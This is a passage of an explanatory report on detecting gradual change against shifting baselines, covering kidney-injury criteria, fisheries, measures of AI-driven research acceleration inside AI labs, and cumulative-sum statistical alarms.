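| 7 | 1.08 | 0.08 | 1.35 | 1.35 |
| 10 | 1.20 | 0.08 | 1.30 | 1.5 |
| 20 | 1.60 | 0.08 | 1.21 | 2.0 |
| 40 | 2.40 | 0.08 | 1.13 | 3.0 |
| 60 | 3.20 | 0.08 | 1.10 | 4.0 |

A doctor who looks back only 48 hours or seven days never finds enough of a rise to make the diagnosis. The ratio of creatinine to its level seven days earlier peaks at 1.35 and then falls, because the daily increase stays the same while the level keeps rising. By day 60, creatinine has quadrupled, which suggests that the kidneys are filtering roughly a quarter as much as before. From a starting level of 0.80, any steady rise slower than about 0.057 a day would meet neither creatinine criterion.

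With day 0 as a fixed baseline, the patient passes the 1.5 multiple on day 10 and the multiples for the second and third stages of severity, 2.0 and 3.0, on days 20 and 40. In practice, the diagnosis would depend on which earlier result the doctor had and whether the doctor presumed the rise was recent.

The short window helps find sudden injury, which may need an immediate response. To cover slower cases, KDIGO added a wider category called acute kidney disease. *Harmonizing acute and chronic kidney disease definition and classification*, by Lameire, Levin and colleagues, explains that it covers harmful abnormalities lasting up to three months, including those that are milder than acute kidney injury or develop over more than seven days.

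These slower or milder cases are common and serious. Lameire and colleagues cite data showing that acute kidney disease without acute injury is nearly three times as common as acute injury. They also describe a study that followed 36,118 hospital patients for a median of 2.6 years and recorded who developed chronic kidney disease or kidney failure, or died. Compared with patients who had no acute kidney disease, the risk of these outcomes was 2.26 times as high for those who had it without an acute injury and 2.51 times as high for those who had it after one. The difference between these two groups could be due to chance.

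On its *Acute Kidney Injury* page, KDIGO announces a draft 2026 guideline that covers both conditions, the first major update since 2012. In the draft, KDIGO keeps a seven-day window for acute kidney injury and tells doctors to establish a baseline creatinine value for every patient with a suspected or confirmed injury. This is not yet standard in research, where a third of the studies in one review of routine laboratory data had not determined a baseline.

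### Doubts about the field evidence

Few studies of shifting baselines meet both of Papworth and colleagues' conditions. As late as 2020, *Investigating the implications of shifting baseline syndrome on conservation* described the empirical evidence as scarce. The Gulf of California survey took place where fish had clearly declined, but it relied on fishers' memories for what each generation had seen. The study of overweight children comes closer than most to meeting both conditions, because its survey data include both the parents' answers and the children's measurements.

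*Is there evidence of shifting baseline syndrome*, one of the more relevant studies for AI labs, examined how environmental managers judged bird numbers. It found that the managers' experience made no significant difference to their estimates of current, maximum or target numbers. A larger sample might have revealed a difference, but the researchers calculated that it would be too small to matter much in practice. Lab staff are more like these managers than like fishers, since they are professionals who can consult data. They may be less prone to shifting baselines than the fisheries studies suggest, at least if they use the data.

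Memory is also an unreliable record of the past. When researchers compared fishers' memories with catch records from 1 to 50 years earlier, they found that fishers recalled their good and poor catches reasonably well but overestimated their typical catches, especially those from longer ago. This error makes a fishery's decline look larger than it was. If AI lab staff made the same error, they would remember the old pace as faster than it was and underestimate the speed-up.

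A shifted norm can also be reasonable to use. Someone deciding whether to buy a winter coat should rely on recent winters, and a lab manager planning next quarter's computing needs should use the latest pace of research. But the same norm is misleading when used to measure how much the climate or the pace has changed. A lab therefore needs two baselines, a recent one for planning and an old one for detecting change. Recent norms can also mislead judgements of harm, because a child's weight does not become healthier when classmates gain weight too.

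### Old records, photographs and fixed reference values

Ecologists have recovered older baselines from records made for other purposes. Sáenz-Arroyo (2006) used early travellers' accounts to reconstruct past marine life in the Gulf of California. The accounts include evidence about a pearl oyster fishery that collapsed after two thousand years. She and her coauthors argue that people should review such accounts before deciding how to manage marine ecosystems.

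Photographs make the comparison easier still. In *The Catches of Global Marine Fisheries*, Pauly (2016) showed pictures of anglers with their trophy fish in Key West, Florida, from 1956, the 1980s and 2007. In his caption for the 1980s, he describes the anglers as "still happy and proud". The pictures come from the research behind *Documenting loss of large trophy fish from the Florida Keys*. That paper also describes how lightly fished places can stand in for the past. For example, the biomass of large predators per unit area is more than 60 times as great on reefs in the remote northwestern Hawaiian Islands as around the more heavily fished main islands.

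Written records can be wrong too. According to Pauly, over-reporting by China long hid a decline in the world's fish catch that began in the late 1980s. Imperial College London's *Village bird study highlights loss of wildlife knowledge*, a press release about Papworth and colleagues' work, warns that time can distort individual and collective memories. It concludes that nothing can replace long-term independent monitoring as a source of baselines.

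Medicine uses fixed reference values as well as personal records. Doctors stage chronic kidney disease partly by how well the kidneys filter blood, so a patient whose kidneys have failed slowly still reaches the threshold. A growth chart does the same for a child's weight, as long as nobody redraws it to match heavier children.

Each person's own records are still necessary because the same reading can mean different things for different people. Lameire and colleagues give the example of two patients whose kidneys recover to similar levels of filtration after an acute injury. One is back to normal, while the other has permanently lost function, and only their results from before the injury can distinguish the two cases.

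Most of these methods recover an old level, such as the size of a fish or the amount of creatinine in the blood. To recover an old rate of progress, a lab needs at least two dated results from the earlier period, measured on a scale that still works for its current models.

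## Ways to measure research speed inside an AI lab

A dated record of research speed is useful for comparison years later only if the quantity it measures still means the same thing. AI labs and their reviewers have tried asking staff, running trials, counting code and rating how much of the work AI does. All of these methods have errors, but for detecting change, the size of an error matters less than whether it stays constant. If staff always claimed 1.5 times their true labour uplift, a rise in their claims from 2 to 4 would still mean that uplift had doubled, but the same rise would not show this if they exaggerated more in one year than in another.

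### What developers believe about their own speed

In early 2025, METR ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced open-source developers. The developers listed tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly chose which ones they could use AI on. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% (METR, 2026). But the developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, according to Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher.

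The slowdown is out of date, because the tools have improved greatly and Kwa attributes part of the misjudgement to inexperience with AI. But the error shows how self-reports can distort a trend. Developers who took 19% longer with AI were working at 0.84 times their speed without it, so those who claimed 1.2 times overstated their speed by a factor of 1.4. Suppose the same developers later learned to judge their speed correctly, and better tools made them twice as fast as without AI. Their claims would have risen 1.7-fold, from 1.2 to 2, while their true speed had risen 2.4-fold. Self-reports therefore understate an acceleration when people exaggerate at first and then become more accurate.

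### Trials that lose their most enthusiastic users

A randomised trial avoids this problem because it measures time instead of relying on opinions. METR began its second one in August 2025, with 10 developers from the first trial and 47 new ones, who submitted more than 800 tasks. AI cut the time per task by 18% for the original developers (the interval runs from 38% less time to 9% more) and by 4% for the new ones (15% less to 9% more). METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low.

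By then, many developers did not want to do half their work without AI, and some refused to take part. Participants chose which tasks to submit before the random draw, and 30% to 50% said they had held some back because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours without it. Another completed none of the tasks that had to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged some people from taking part.

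An invented example shows how much the choice of tasks could distort a trial's result. A developer has ten tasks that each take ten hours by hand. AI saves no time on six of them and cuts the other four to two hours each. The ten tasks take 68 hours with AI instead of 100, a speed-up of 1.47 times. If the developer submits only the six tasks on which AI saves no time, the trial shows no speed-up.

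This bias is likely to grow as AI improves, because there will be more tasks that developers refuse to do without it. A lab that repeated the same trial every year could measure the same uplift each time while the true uplift rose. METR is considering shorter experiments with higher pay, and a fixed set of required tasks. It could also assign each developer to work entirely with AI or entirely without it. That would stop developers from choosing tasks strategically, but even more might refuse to take part.

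METR is also trying a method that doesn't require anyone to work without AI. According to Anthropic's account of research by outside groups, Claude estimates how long a task would have taken without AI, and METR compares the estimate with the time the task actually took. Preliminary results indicate that newer models save considerably more time than older ones. METR checked Claude's estimates against known completion times from an earlier study and found that the two were correlated. They would also be correlated if every estimate were double the true time, but that error would cancel out when comparing one year with another. If a new version of Claude took over the estimating and made a different error, the old tasks would need new estimates too.

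### Surveys of speed and value

Surveys are cheaper than trials, but the answers depend heavily on the question. Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and founders. It asked how much faster AI made their work and, separately, how much more value they produced with it. The two can differ because people use AI for things they wouldn't otherwise bother with. For example, a researcher might build an interactive data display in an hour instead of a week, which is a large gain in speed on a task of little importance.

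The median respondent reported a threefold gain in speed, but the median answers to three questions about value were between 1.4 and 2. A lab that switched from asking about value to asking about speed could therefore record a large rise in uplift without any change in its research.

On one of the value questions, respondents also gave figures for other years. The median was 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, with a forecast of 2.5 times for March 2027. Respondents gave all three answers in the same sitting, so the figures don't track how their answers changed over time. The 2025 figure relies on memory, and people who believe AI has improved quickly may remember it as less useful than they thought at the time. METR hopes to survey the same people again, which would show whether their answers for 2027 match the forecast. A lab could also ask them again about 2026 to see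 whether their memory of that year had changed.

METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group. METR tentatively attributes this to staff knowing about the 2025 trial and therefore discounting their own impressions. If that is right, a lab whose staff had just read about the trial might record a fall in uplift even if their actual uplift had not changed.

Most known errors in self-reports are overstatements. METR notes that surveys have tended to give larger estimates than field experiments, although the surveys are mostly more recent and so cover better AI. It also looked closely at seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could examine public work for two of them, and concluded that both had overstated their gains. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and they may not be typical.

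A single answer can also skew a small survey inside a lab. Fewer than 20 people answered Anthropic's survey for the Claude Opus 4.6 system card, which describes the model's tests, so one answer could move the result by more than five percentage points. In its review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR found that the company had mistakenly counted a missing response as a negative answer, which would make automation look less advanced. METR has since suggested asking managers or people who study productivity, because they may judge a whole team's gains better than individuals judge their own.

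### What eight times as much code implies

Records of code don't depend on anyone's opinion, but inferring research speed from them takes judgment. In a July 2026 analysis, Kwa estimated the labour uplift implied by Anthropic's eightfold rise in code per person. He presents the conclusion as his own and says others at METR disagree.

He starts with a standard economic formula. Suppose researchers used to spend a share β of their time on code, code output has risen by a factor *M*, and AI has not helped with anything else. Then:

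labour uplift = M^β

Kwa takes β to be one half, so the uplift is the square root of 8, or 2.83. The formula assumes that code can partly replace other research work, such as thinking and writing. Eight times as much code would be worth more if code could fully replace that work, and less if the extra code were useless without more of that work.

To allow for this, Kwa uses a more general formula with a parameter σ, which measures how easily code and other work can replace each other. If AI makes each hour of coding *g* times as productive, the labour uplift *U* and the rise in code output are:

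U = [β × g^(σ−1) + (1 − β)]^(1/(σ−1))

M = g^σ / U^(σ−1)

At σ = 1, these reduce to the simpler formula. The table gives some of Kwa's results for an eightfold rise in code.

| σ | Rise in code per hour of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Labour uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23.3 times | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8.0 times | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 times | 95% | 3.07 |

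The uplift hardly varies because the effects offset each other. When code is a poor substitute for other work, researchers spend less time on it, so they could have produced eight times as much code only if AI had made coding extremely fast. This leaves them many hours for the rest of their research. When code is a good substitute, they spend nearly all their time coding, so a much smaller gain per hour is enough to produce that much code.

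This stability depends on the rise in code output being eightfold, which is close to the factor of about 7.4 at which Kwa shows σ matters least. If output rose twentyfold, the same formulas would give a labour uplift of 3.4 at σ = 0.5 and 6.0 at σ = 2, so we could infer much less about research from an equally exact line count.

The estimate also assumes that a line of code is worth as much as before. In METR's first trial, developers who worked both with and without AI added somewhere between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines when they could use it. If AI inflates the number of lines in Anthropic's code by a factor of 1.83, Kwa's central figure, the real rise in output is 4.4-fold. With that rise, the labour uplift is between 1.84 and 2.08 in a version of the model where AI helps more with routine code than with critical code.

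Researchers may also write code that adds little. Kwa's colleagues, for example, have used AI to build a diagram of a project's task dependencies that they would not have made by hand. Some people may code more because it has become more fun. Kwa does not think these effects explain most of the rise. Output per person was already 2.5 times its old level in the last quarter of 2025, when AI probably wrote most of the code, and it reached 5.8 times in the next quarter. AI padding its code could explain much of the early rise but less of the later one. Kwa's central estimate is a labour uplift of about 2.5 from coding agents alone, and more if AI helps with other work.

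The group of people counted can also change over time. Anthropic divides its code by the number of "active contributors", meaning everyone who has written code in the previous twelve months. The average would probably fall if sales staff started writing small programs, even if researchers were as productive as ever, and it would rise if occasional contributors stopped. Lines of code are also easy to inflate on purpose, so the measure would become less useful if a lab rewarded staff for it or a regulator relied on it.

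### The share of research that AI leads

A lab can also record who does the work. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development. Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026) reported that the company would publish such measures regularly.

The word "leads" comes from a scale that Epoch AI proposed in *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026). O\*NET is a database that economists use to break American jobs down into tasks. Its tasks are too broad to describe an AI researcher's work, so Epoch AI listed more than sixty narrower ones, such as monitoring a training run, and rated AI's part in each from 0 to 5. At level 3, "collaborates", AI does large parts of the task under close human direction. At level 4, "leads", AI is "completing most of the task end to end from a high-level ask", while a person supervises, corrects and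 approves. At level 5, "autonomous", people have little or no involvement.

IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, states that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's internal AI research and development, up from below 1% in February. According to the report, Anthropic placed more than 90% of the work at level 3 or above but none at level 5, so Claude does not do a quarter of the research unaided.

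To produce these figures, Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from its July 2026 work records, Slack messages and other documents. It grouped them into a tree of 542 categories, 378 of them at the most detailed level. Claude then investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model assigned the automation level.

The rise from under 1% to 26% in six months may have come from a gradual change. If AI had slowly taken over more of many similar tasks, a large group of them could have crossed from level 3 to level 4 at about the same time. The yes/no lake records in Liu and colleagues' experiments similarly made gradual change look sudden. Publishing the share of work at every level would make a gradual build-up easier to see.

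AI's measured share of the work also depends on which tasks are counted. Suppose AI leads 26 of every 100 hours of work at a lab. AI then makes it easy to add another 100 hours of minor analyses, all led by AI. Its share rises to 63%, although people do as much of the original work as before. A fixed list of tasks would prevent this, but the list would go out of date as research changed. Epoch AI acknowledges that AI might eventually advance research in ways that a list of today's human tasks leaves out.

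The ratings could also drift because Claude does the rating, and a new version might interpret "most of the task" differently. Anthropic could check for this by having each new version rate the same sample of old cases. Outsiders may also be able to check, since Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to embed evaluators from several independent organisations, who would monitor these measures with access comparable to that of its internal risk teams.

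AI agents' average score on research tasks can also rise or fall when the mix of tasks changes, even if the agents stay the same. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running finished models).

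Such tests also quickly become too easy to be useful. In CORE-Bench, for example, a model gets the code and data behind a published paper and must reproduce the results. According to Anthropic, models succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had saturated the test fifteen months later.

### Agent hours, computing power and other records

OpenAI has published a measure of how much its agents work. Fortune (2026) reports that in mid-August its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* explains that this measures running time. For every eight hours a person works, agents run for a total of 24.8 hours, including any agents that other agents start. Time spent on a failed approach counts as much as time spent finding a better training method.

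A lab could double this figure by running twice as many agents, and a faster model that finished the same work in half the time would lower it. The figure is useful for tracking how researchers' working habits are changing. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's researchers are also writing code faster and running more experiments, but cautions that the overall pace of progress probably won't increase as much as these measures because research has many possible bottlenecks.

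Chan and colleagues propose 14 measures and recommend using them together, since no single one tracks automation perfectly. Some depend less on opinion than a survey does. For instance, a lab could keep dated lists of the actions AI may take without human approval. A reviewer could compare this year's list with one from two years ago, as long as both describe the actions the same way. The lists would show which actions the lab permits, but not how often its AI systems take them.

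Records of money and computing power are harder to interpret. Chan and colleagues suggest that automation would shift computing power towards running models inside the company and raise the share of research spending that goes to computing instead of people. But higher chip prices would also raise that share. Falling headcount could be another sign of automation, but headcount might not fall at a lab that was expanding while it automated.

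Measuring over a short period can also mislead. Anthropic's September figures on how it divides its computing power cover a single week, 13 to 20 July 2026. A large training run could dominate one week and be over by the next, so any later comparison should use longer periods. Anthropic also cautions that safety research usually needs less computing power than training a leading model, so safety's share of the total does not show how much effort goes into it.

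By far the closest measure of research speed is the yearly reduction in the computing power needed to reach a given score on a test. If a lab needs half as much as it did a year ago, it has become twice as efficient. Comparing this year's reduction with earlier ones shows whether efficiency is improving faster. Chan and colleagues think the data may already exist for some tests, but that companies might have to train additional models for others.

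### From labour uplift to overall pace

Most of these measures concern researchers and their tools. Estimating research acceleration from them requires converting labour uplift into the overall pace of progress. The toy model here simplifies one by Ajeya Cotra, who forecasts AI progress.

Suppose that half of a lab's progress comes from its growing supply of computing power and half from research. AI that helps researchers leaves the growth in computing power unchanged. It speeds up the research half, but by less than the labour uplift *u*, because experiments still take time and people working faster get in each other's way. Suppose, then, that research speed rises with the square root of *u*:

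pace = 0.5 + 0.5 × √u

When the uplift *u* is 1, research runs at its old pace, which is set to 1. If AI doubles what researchers can do, the pace rises to only about 1.2. It reaches 1.5 when uplift is fourfold and 2 when uplift is ninefold.

Kwa uses a different conversion, from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt. If computing power stays the same, the speed-up in research and development is the labour uplift raised to the power 0.55.

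| Labour uplift | Pace in the toy model | Speed-up by Greenblatt's conversion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 2.1 |
| 9 | 2.0 | 3.3 |

Under Greenblatt's conversion, a labour uplift of only about 3.5-fold would double the speed. The choice of conversion therefore affects whether a lab's figures look consistent. METR estimated that the pace at Anthropic had doubled. If AI's help to researchers were the only cause, the toy model would require a ninefold uplift, more than twice what Anthropic's staff claimed in March 2026. Under Greenblatt's conversion, the uplift they claimed would be enough.

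In both conversions, the overall pace doubles well after labour uplift does. If uplift starts at 1 and doubles every year, the pace takes just under two years to double by Greenblatt's conversion and a little over three in the toy model. If a lab waited for its pace to double before taking precautions, its researchers would by then be working 3.5 times as fast as they would without AI by Greenblatt's conversion, or nine times as fast in the toy model.

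The early part of the change is also hard to detect in the pace itself. If uplift stopped at 2, the toy model's pace would stay at about 1.2. The invented lab's measured monthly gains are typically off by half a point, so it would need about 25 months of results for the average gain to stand two standard errors above the old pace of 1.0. In practice, detection would take even longer, because a research idea has to go into a finished model before it can raise the lab's scores. Measurements of labour uplift could reveal the change much sooner if their own errors stayed constant.

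The toy model leaves out diminishing returns. Researchers may use up the easiest improvements first, so each later one takes more work. If improvements became twice as hard to find while labour uplift rose to 4, the two effects would cancel in the research half, and the pace would stay at 1. The lab would be depending heavily on AI just to keep up its old speed, and anyone watching only the pace would miss that dependence.

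It also assumes that computing power always contributes the same amount. If that contribution grew by half, the pace would rise to 1.25 with no help from AI, the same pace a labour uplift of 2.25 would produce. Kwa notes that computing power is tripling every year, and by Greenblatt's conversion this alone multiplies effective research input by about 1.6 a year. A lab therefore has to record its computing power as well as its pace before it can attribute a speed-up to AI.

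Other bottlenecks could make the true relationship weaker or stronger than a square root. Researchers interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* expected a shortage of computing power for experiments to limit progress even if AI provided abundant research labour. They also thought AI could get more out of each experiment by designing it better and testing at smaller scale. The report's range for the overall pace in the scenario they discussed was 2 to 20 times as fast, which shows how uncertain any conversion becomes when automation goes far beyond present experience.

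### Comparing the measures

In the table, a *leading* measure tends to change before the overall pace does, and a *lagging* one changes with it or afterwards. The ratings are rough judgements based on the evidence above. "Gaming" includes innocent changes people make to their behaviour once they know that a number matters.

| Measure | Leading or lagging | Ease of gaming | Stability of meaning over years |
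|---|---|---|---|
| AI scores on research tasks | Leading | Moderate, since a lab can train models for the test | Low, because models soon reach the top |
| Staff estimates of uplift | Leading | Easy | Low; better if the same people answer the same questions |
| Randomised trials | Leading | Hard | Low, because more people refuse to work without AI |
| Code merged per person | Leading | Very easy | Low, because the value of a line changes |
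| Share of work AI leads | Leading | Moderate; harder if outsiders check the ratings | Moderate, if the lab rechecks the rater and the task list |
| Agent-workdays per human workday | Leading | Very easy | Low, because agents' speed and usefulness change |
| Lists of what AI may do without approval | Leading | Moderate, since practice may differ from the list | Fairly high, if the lab describes actions consistently |
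| Computing power needed for a fixed score | Lagging | Moderate | High, while the test can still tell models apart |
| Gain per month on a capability index | Lagging | Moderate | Fairly high, if a point means the same all along the scale |

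## Statistical alarms for a slow drift

Once a lab has chosen a measure, such as the monthly gain on a capability index, someone has to decide after each new reading whether the pace has changed. Statisticians call this *sequential detection*. A rule fixed in advance determines when to raise an alarm, based only on the readings so far, whereas an analyst looking for a change of pace in a finished record of model releases can also use later data.

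This section's worked example is a noisier version of the invented lab. Its index gains 1 point a month on average, and each measured gain has an independent normal error with a standard deviation of 1 point, twice the earlier figure. The pace then doubles to 2 points a month, either all at once or evenly over 12 months.

### Judging each month alone

A *Shewhart chart*, the oldest kind of control chart, compares each new reading with a fixed limit, without using earlier ones. The reviewer who raised an alarm whenever one month's gain passed a trigger was using this method. Engineers usually set the limit three standard deviations from the normal value, so in the example any gain above 4 would raise an alarm. After the pace doubled, only about one month in 44 would pass that limit.

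With the limit lowered to about 3.75, the chart would produce a false alarm every 338 months on average and would still take about 25 months to detect the doubling. Bourazas (2026) explains in *Statistical Process Control* that a test of a single reading has little power against a small change, and that a Shewhart chart cannot combine evidence from several readings.

### Page's cumulative sum

In 1954 the statistician E. S. Page proposed a chart that adds the evidence up. It is known as the *cumulative sum*, or CUSUM:

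S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + x(t) − k), with an alarm when S(t) reaches h

Here x(t) is the gain in month t, and the sum starts at zero. The *reference value* k is the gain a month must exceed to count as evidence of a speed-up. It should be halfway between the old pace and the new pace the lab wants to detect, so the example uses k = 1.5. The sum then tends to fall by half a point a month at the old pace and rise by half a point a month at the new one. The *decision limit* h sets how much evidence must build up before the alarm, and the example uses h = 4.

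Suppose the lab measures monthly gains of 1.2, 2.4, 0.7, 2.9, 2.6, 2.3 and 2.8. The sum goes 0, 0.9, 0.1, 1.5, 2.6, 3.4 and 4.7, so the alarm comes in the seventh month. All seven gains are well below the single-month limit of 3.75.

The sum can't go below zero. Otherwise, several slow years at a lab would build up a large negative total that a real speed-up would have to cancel before it could raise the alarm.

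An approximation by David Siegmund, which Bourazas gives, covers both false alarms and detection delay. Let *a* be k minus the true pace, in standard deviations, and let *b* be h + 1.166. Then:

average months to an alarm ≈ (e^(2ab) − 2ab − 1) / (2a²)

At the old pace, *a* is 0.5, and the formula predicts a false alarm about every 338 months. After a jump to 2, *a* is −0.5, and the alarm comes after about 8 months. The table compares the two charts after jumps of different sizes.

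| Pace after the jump | Months to an alarm, single-month limit of 3.75 | Months to an alarm, cumulative sum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no change) | 338 | 338 |
| 1.5 | 82 | 27 |
| 2 | 25 | 8 |
| 3 | 4 | 3 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 |

The cumulative sum has a large advantage for small changes and almost none for big ones. Bourazas notes that people often run both charts together. A mirror-image sum can detect slowdowns, but adding it would halve the time between false alarms to about 169 months.

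Demonstrations can make the cumulative sum method look faster than it is. In Bourazas's simulated data, a Shewhart chart misses a small shift, while the cumulative sum passes its limit on the third sample after the shift. By Siegmund's formula, detecting a shift of that size would take about 22 samples on average.

Another common chart is the *exponentially weighted moving average*, which updates a running average each month:

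Z(t) = λx(t) + (1 − λ)Z(t−1)

With λ = 0.1, the newest month contributes a tenth of the average, and each month's weight then shrinks by a tenth every month. The chart raises an alarm when the average moves too far from a fixed target. Like the cumulative sum, it combines evidence from many months. Some statisticians have proposed smoothing the data two or three times, but *A Critique of a Variety of "Memory-Based" Process Monitoring Methods* (2021) finds that smoothing once performs as well or better.

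### The same chart during a drift

Suppose instead that the pace climbs evenly, by a twelfth of a point each month, reaches 2 in month 12 and stays there. Without random errors, the cumulative sum stays at zero for the first six months, because the pace has not yet passed 1.5. The sum reaches 1.75 in month 12 and passes 4 in month 17. If the pace had jumped to 2 in month 1, the sum would have reached 4 in month 8.

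By month 17 the index has gained 28.5 points since the drift began, 11.5 more than it would have at the old pace. Random errors would usually make the alarm go off somewhat earlier, because the floor at zero limits the effect of downward errors but not upward ones.

The chart's estimate of when the drift began is also half a year too late. The usual estimate is the month after the sum was last at zero, which here is month 7.

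### The same drift against a rolling baseline

The chart above uses a fixed baseline, the old pace of 1, plus an allowance of 0.5. Suppose the lab instead compares each month with the mean of the previous six months and keeps the same allowance. The table shows both versions without random errors. The *visible excess* is the month's gain minus the baseline, before subtracting the allowance.

| Month | Pace | Excess over the fixed baseline | Sum with the fixed baseline | Excess over the previous six months | Sum with the rolling baseline |
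|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.21 | 0 |
| 6 | 1.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.29 | 0 |
| 9 | 1.75 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0 |
| 12 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.75 | 0.29 | 0 |
| 15 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 3.25 | 0.08 | 0 |
| 17 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 4.25 (alarm) | 0.01 | 0 |
| 18 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 4.75 | 0 | 0 |

With the rolling baseline, the visible excess never passes 3.5/12, or about 0.29 points. This is less than the allowance, so without noise the sum stays at zero. By month 18 the visible excess is gone, even though the lab is permanently twice as fast as it was.

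During a steady drift, a general rule holds:

visible excess = drift per month × lag of the baseline

The *lag* is the average age of the readings in the baseline. If the baseline is the previous six monthly readings, they are 1 to 6 months old, so the lag is 3.5 months. The 48-hour kidney rule missed a slow rise in creatinine because it also compared new readings only with recent ones.

The rule also gives the slowest drift a chart can respond to. With a lag of 3.5 months and an allowance of 0.5, the pace must climb by more than 0.14 points a month, or 1.7 points a year, for the noise-free sum to move.

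A longer window helps little. If the baseline is the mean of the previous 12 months, the lag is 6.5 months and the visible excess peaks at 0.54, so the noise-free sum rises to about 0.1 and then falls. If the lab compares each month with the same month a year earlier, the sum rises to 3 and then falls, because research had begun to speed up in the earlier months too.

A rolling chart could still raise an alarm by luck. If we ignore random errors in the baseline, Siegmund's formula gives an average wait of about 63 months for an alarm at a constant excess of 0.29, but the drift lasts only 12 months.

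Public health agencies use rolling baselines of this kind. The Early Aberration Reporting System (EARS), a widely used set of rules for detecting disease outbreaks, can work with little past data. According to *Applying cusum-based methods for the detection of outbreaks of Ross River virus*, its C1 rule compares today's count with the previous seven days, and its C2 rule leaves a two-day gap between the baseline and today. The gap raises the average lag between the baseline and today from 4 days to 6, so a steady rise would appear 50% larger under C2 than under C1. *Comparison of statistical algorithms for daily syndromic surveillance aberration detection* notes that most of these rules are Shewhart charts with a moving average, although the "C" stands for CUSUM. They are much better suited to detecting a sudden outbreak than a slow increase over several months.

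Boniece, Horváth and Trapani (2025), in *Sequential monitoring for distributional changepoints using degenerate U-statistics*, propose a compromise in which the baseline grows over time but includes only sufficiently old readings. This estimates normal behaviour more precisely than a short fixed period does. It would protect against a drift only if the delay before readings entered the baseline were longer than the drift took to raise an alarm. Otherwise, readings from the faster months would enter the baseline before the alarm.

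### Errors in a fixed baseline

A fixed baseline has to be estimated, and the estimate will have some error. If the example lab averages 12 months to get its old pace, the standard error of that average is 0.29 points.

If the estimate is too low by that amount, the lab sets k at 1.21 instead of 1.5, and false alarms come about every 64 months instead of every 338. If the estimate is too high by the same amount, false alarms become very rare, but the chart takes more than 14 months, instead of 8, to detect a jump to 2. A longer reference period reduces both errors, provided the pace was stable throughout.

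*Statistical methods for healthcare regulation* (Spiegelhalter, Sherlaw-Johnson and colleagues, 2012) describes how the government set English hospital trusts targets for MRSA, a drug-resistant infection, based on each trust's number of cases in a single year, 2003–04. Taunton and Somerset had 37 cases the year before, 23 in the baseline year, and then 40, 41 and 38. It missed its target in three of the four years after the baseline, though at first little had changed except that it had had one lucky year. The paper recommends averaging several periods, or adjusting an unusual starting value towards the overall average.

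The formulas above also assume that one month's error is unrelated to the next, and the false alarm rate changes if that assumption is wrong. Bourazas gives the example of a chart designed for a false alarm every 200 readings. If each reading tends to carry over half of the previous reading's deviation, false alarms come every 38 readings. If each reading tends to deviate half as far in the opposite direction from the previous one, false alarms come every 743 readings.

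An AI lab could have both problems. A strong new base model might lead to several good months in a row even if the long-run pace had not changed. If a test overstates this month's capability score, this month's gain will look too big and next month's too small. The usual remedy is to fit a statistical model of the dependence between months to data from the reference period, then chart only the differences between the observed gains and the model's predictions.

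The lab must also decide what to do after an alarm. *gridcp* (2026), a paper on software for online detection, notes that users can handle several changes by restarting the detection rule after each one. If the lab also adopts the new pace as its baseline each time, it will recreate a rolling baseline that moves in larger steps. It could restart one chart to look for the next change and keep a second with the original baseline.

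### What the optimality results guarantee

Mathematicians have proved that, by one measure, no rule detects a change faster than the cumulative sum, also known as Page's rule. In 1971, Gary Lorden proposed judging a rule by its average delay in the worst case, with the least favorable date for the change and the least helpful data before it. He compared rules whose average time between false alarms met the same minimum. *Beyond boundaries* explains that he showed Page's rule approaches the shortest possible worst-case delay as false alarms become very rare. In 1986, George Moustakides proved that the rule is exactly optimal at any false-alarm rate.

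For the example lab, this means that the cumulative sum's worst-case delay of 8 months for a jump from 1 to 2 is the shortest possible for any rule that averages at least 338 months between false alarms. The 8 months is an average, so the alarm will often take longer. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* calls Lorden's measure pessimistic because it assumes the worst data before the change, and describes a milder alternative by Moshe Pollak.

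The theory also shows how cheaply a cumulative sum can reduce false alarms. Liang, Tartakovsky and Veeravalli (2021), in *Quickest Change Detection with Non-Stationary Post-Change Observations*, give this approximation for rare false alarms:

delay ≈ ln(average time between false alarms) / D

Here D is the average evidence per reading after the change, known as the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*. For a jump of δ standard deviations in normally distributed data, D is δ²/2, or 0.5 in the example. The formula leaves out a constant, so it is better for comparing delays than for predicting one. Doubling the time between false alarms adds ln(2)/0.5, or about 1.4 months, to the delay. With the single-month limit, the same improvement would add about 16 months.

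Both proofs assume a step because Page's rule compares two fixed paces, the old and the new. Each month it adds the logarithm of how many times likelier the reading is at the new pace than at the old one. In the example, that logarithm is x − 1.5, which is why k lies halfway between the two paces. *Optimality of Non-Restarting CUSUM charts* (2012) states the assumption formally, with one fixed distribution before the change and another after it. During a drift, the distribution changes every month, so the theorems don't apply.

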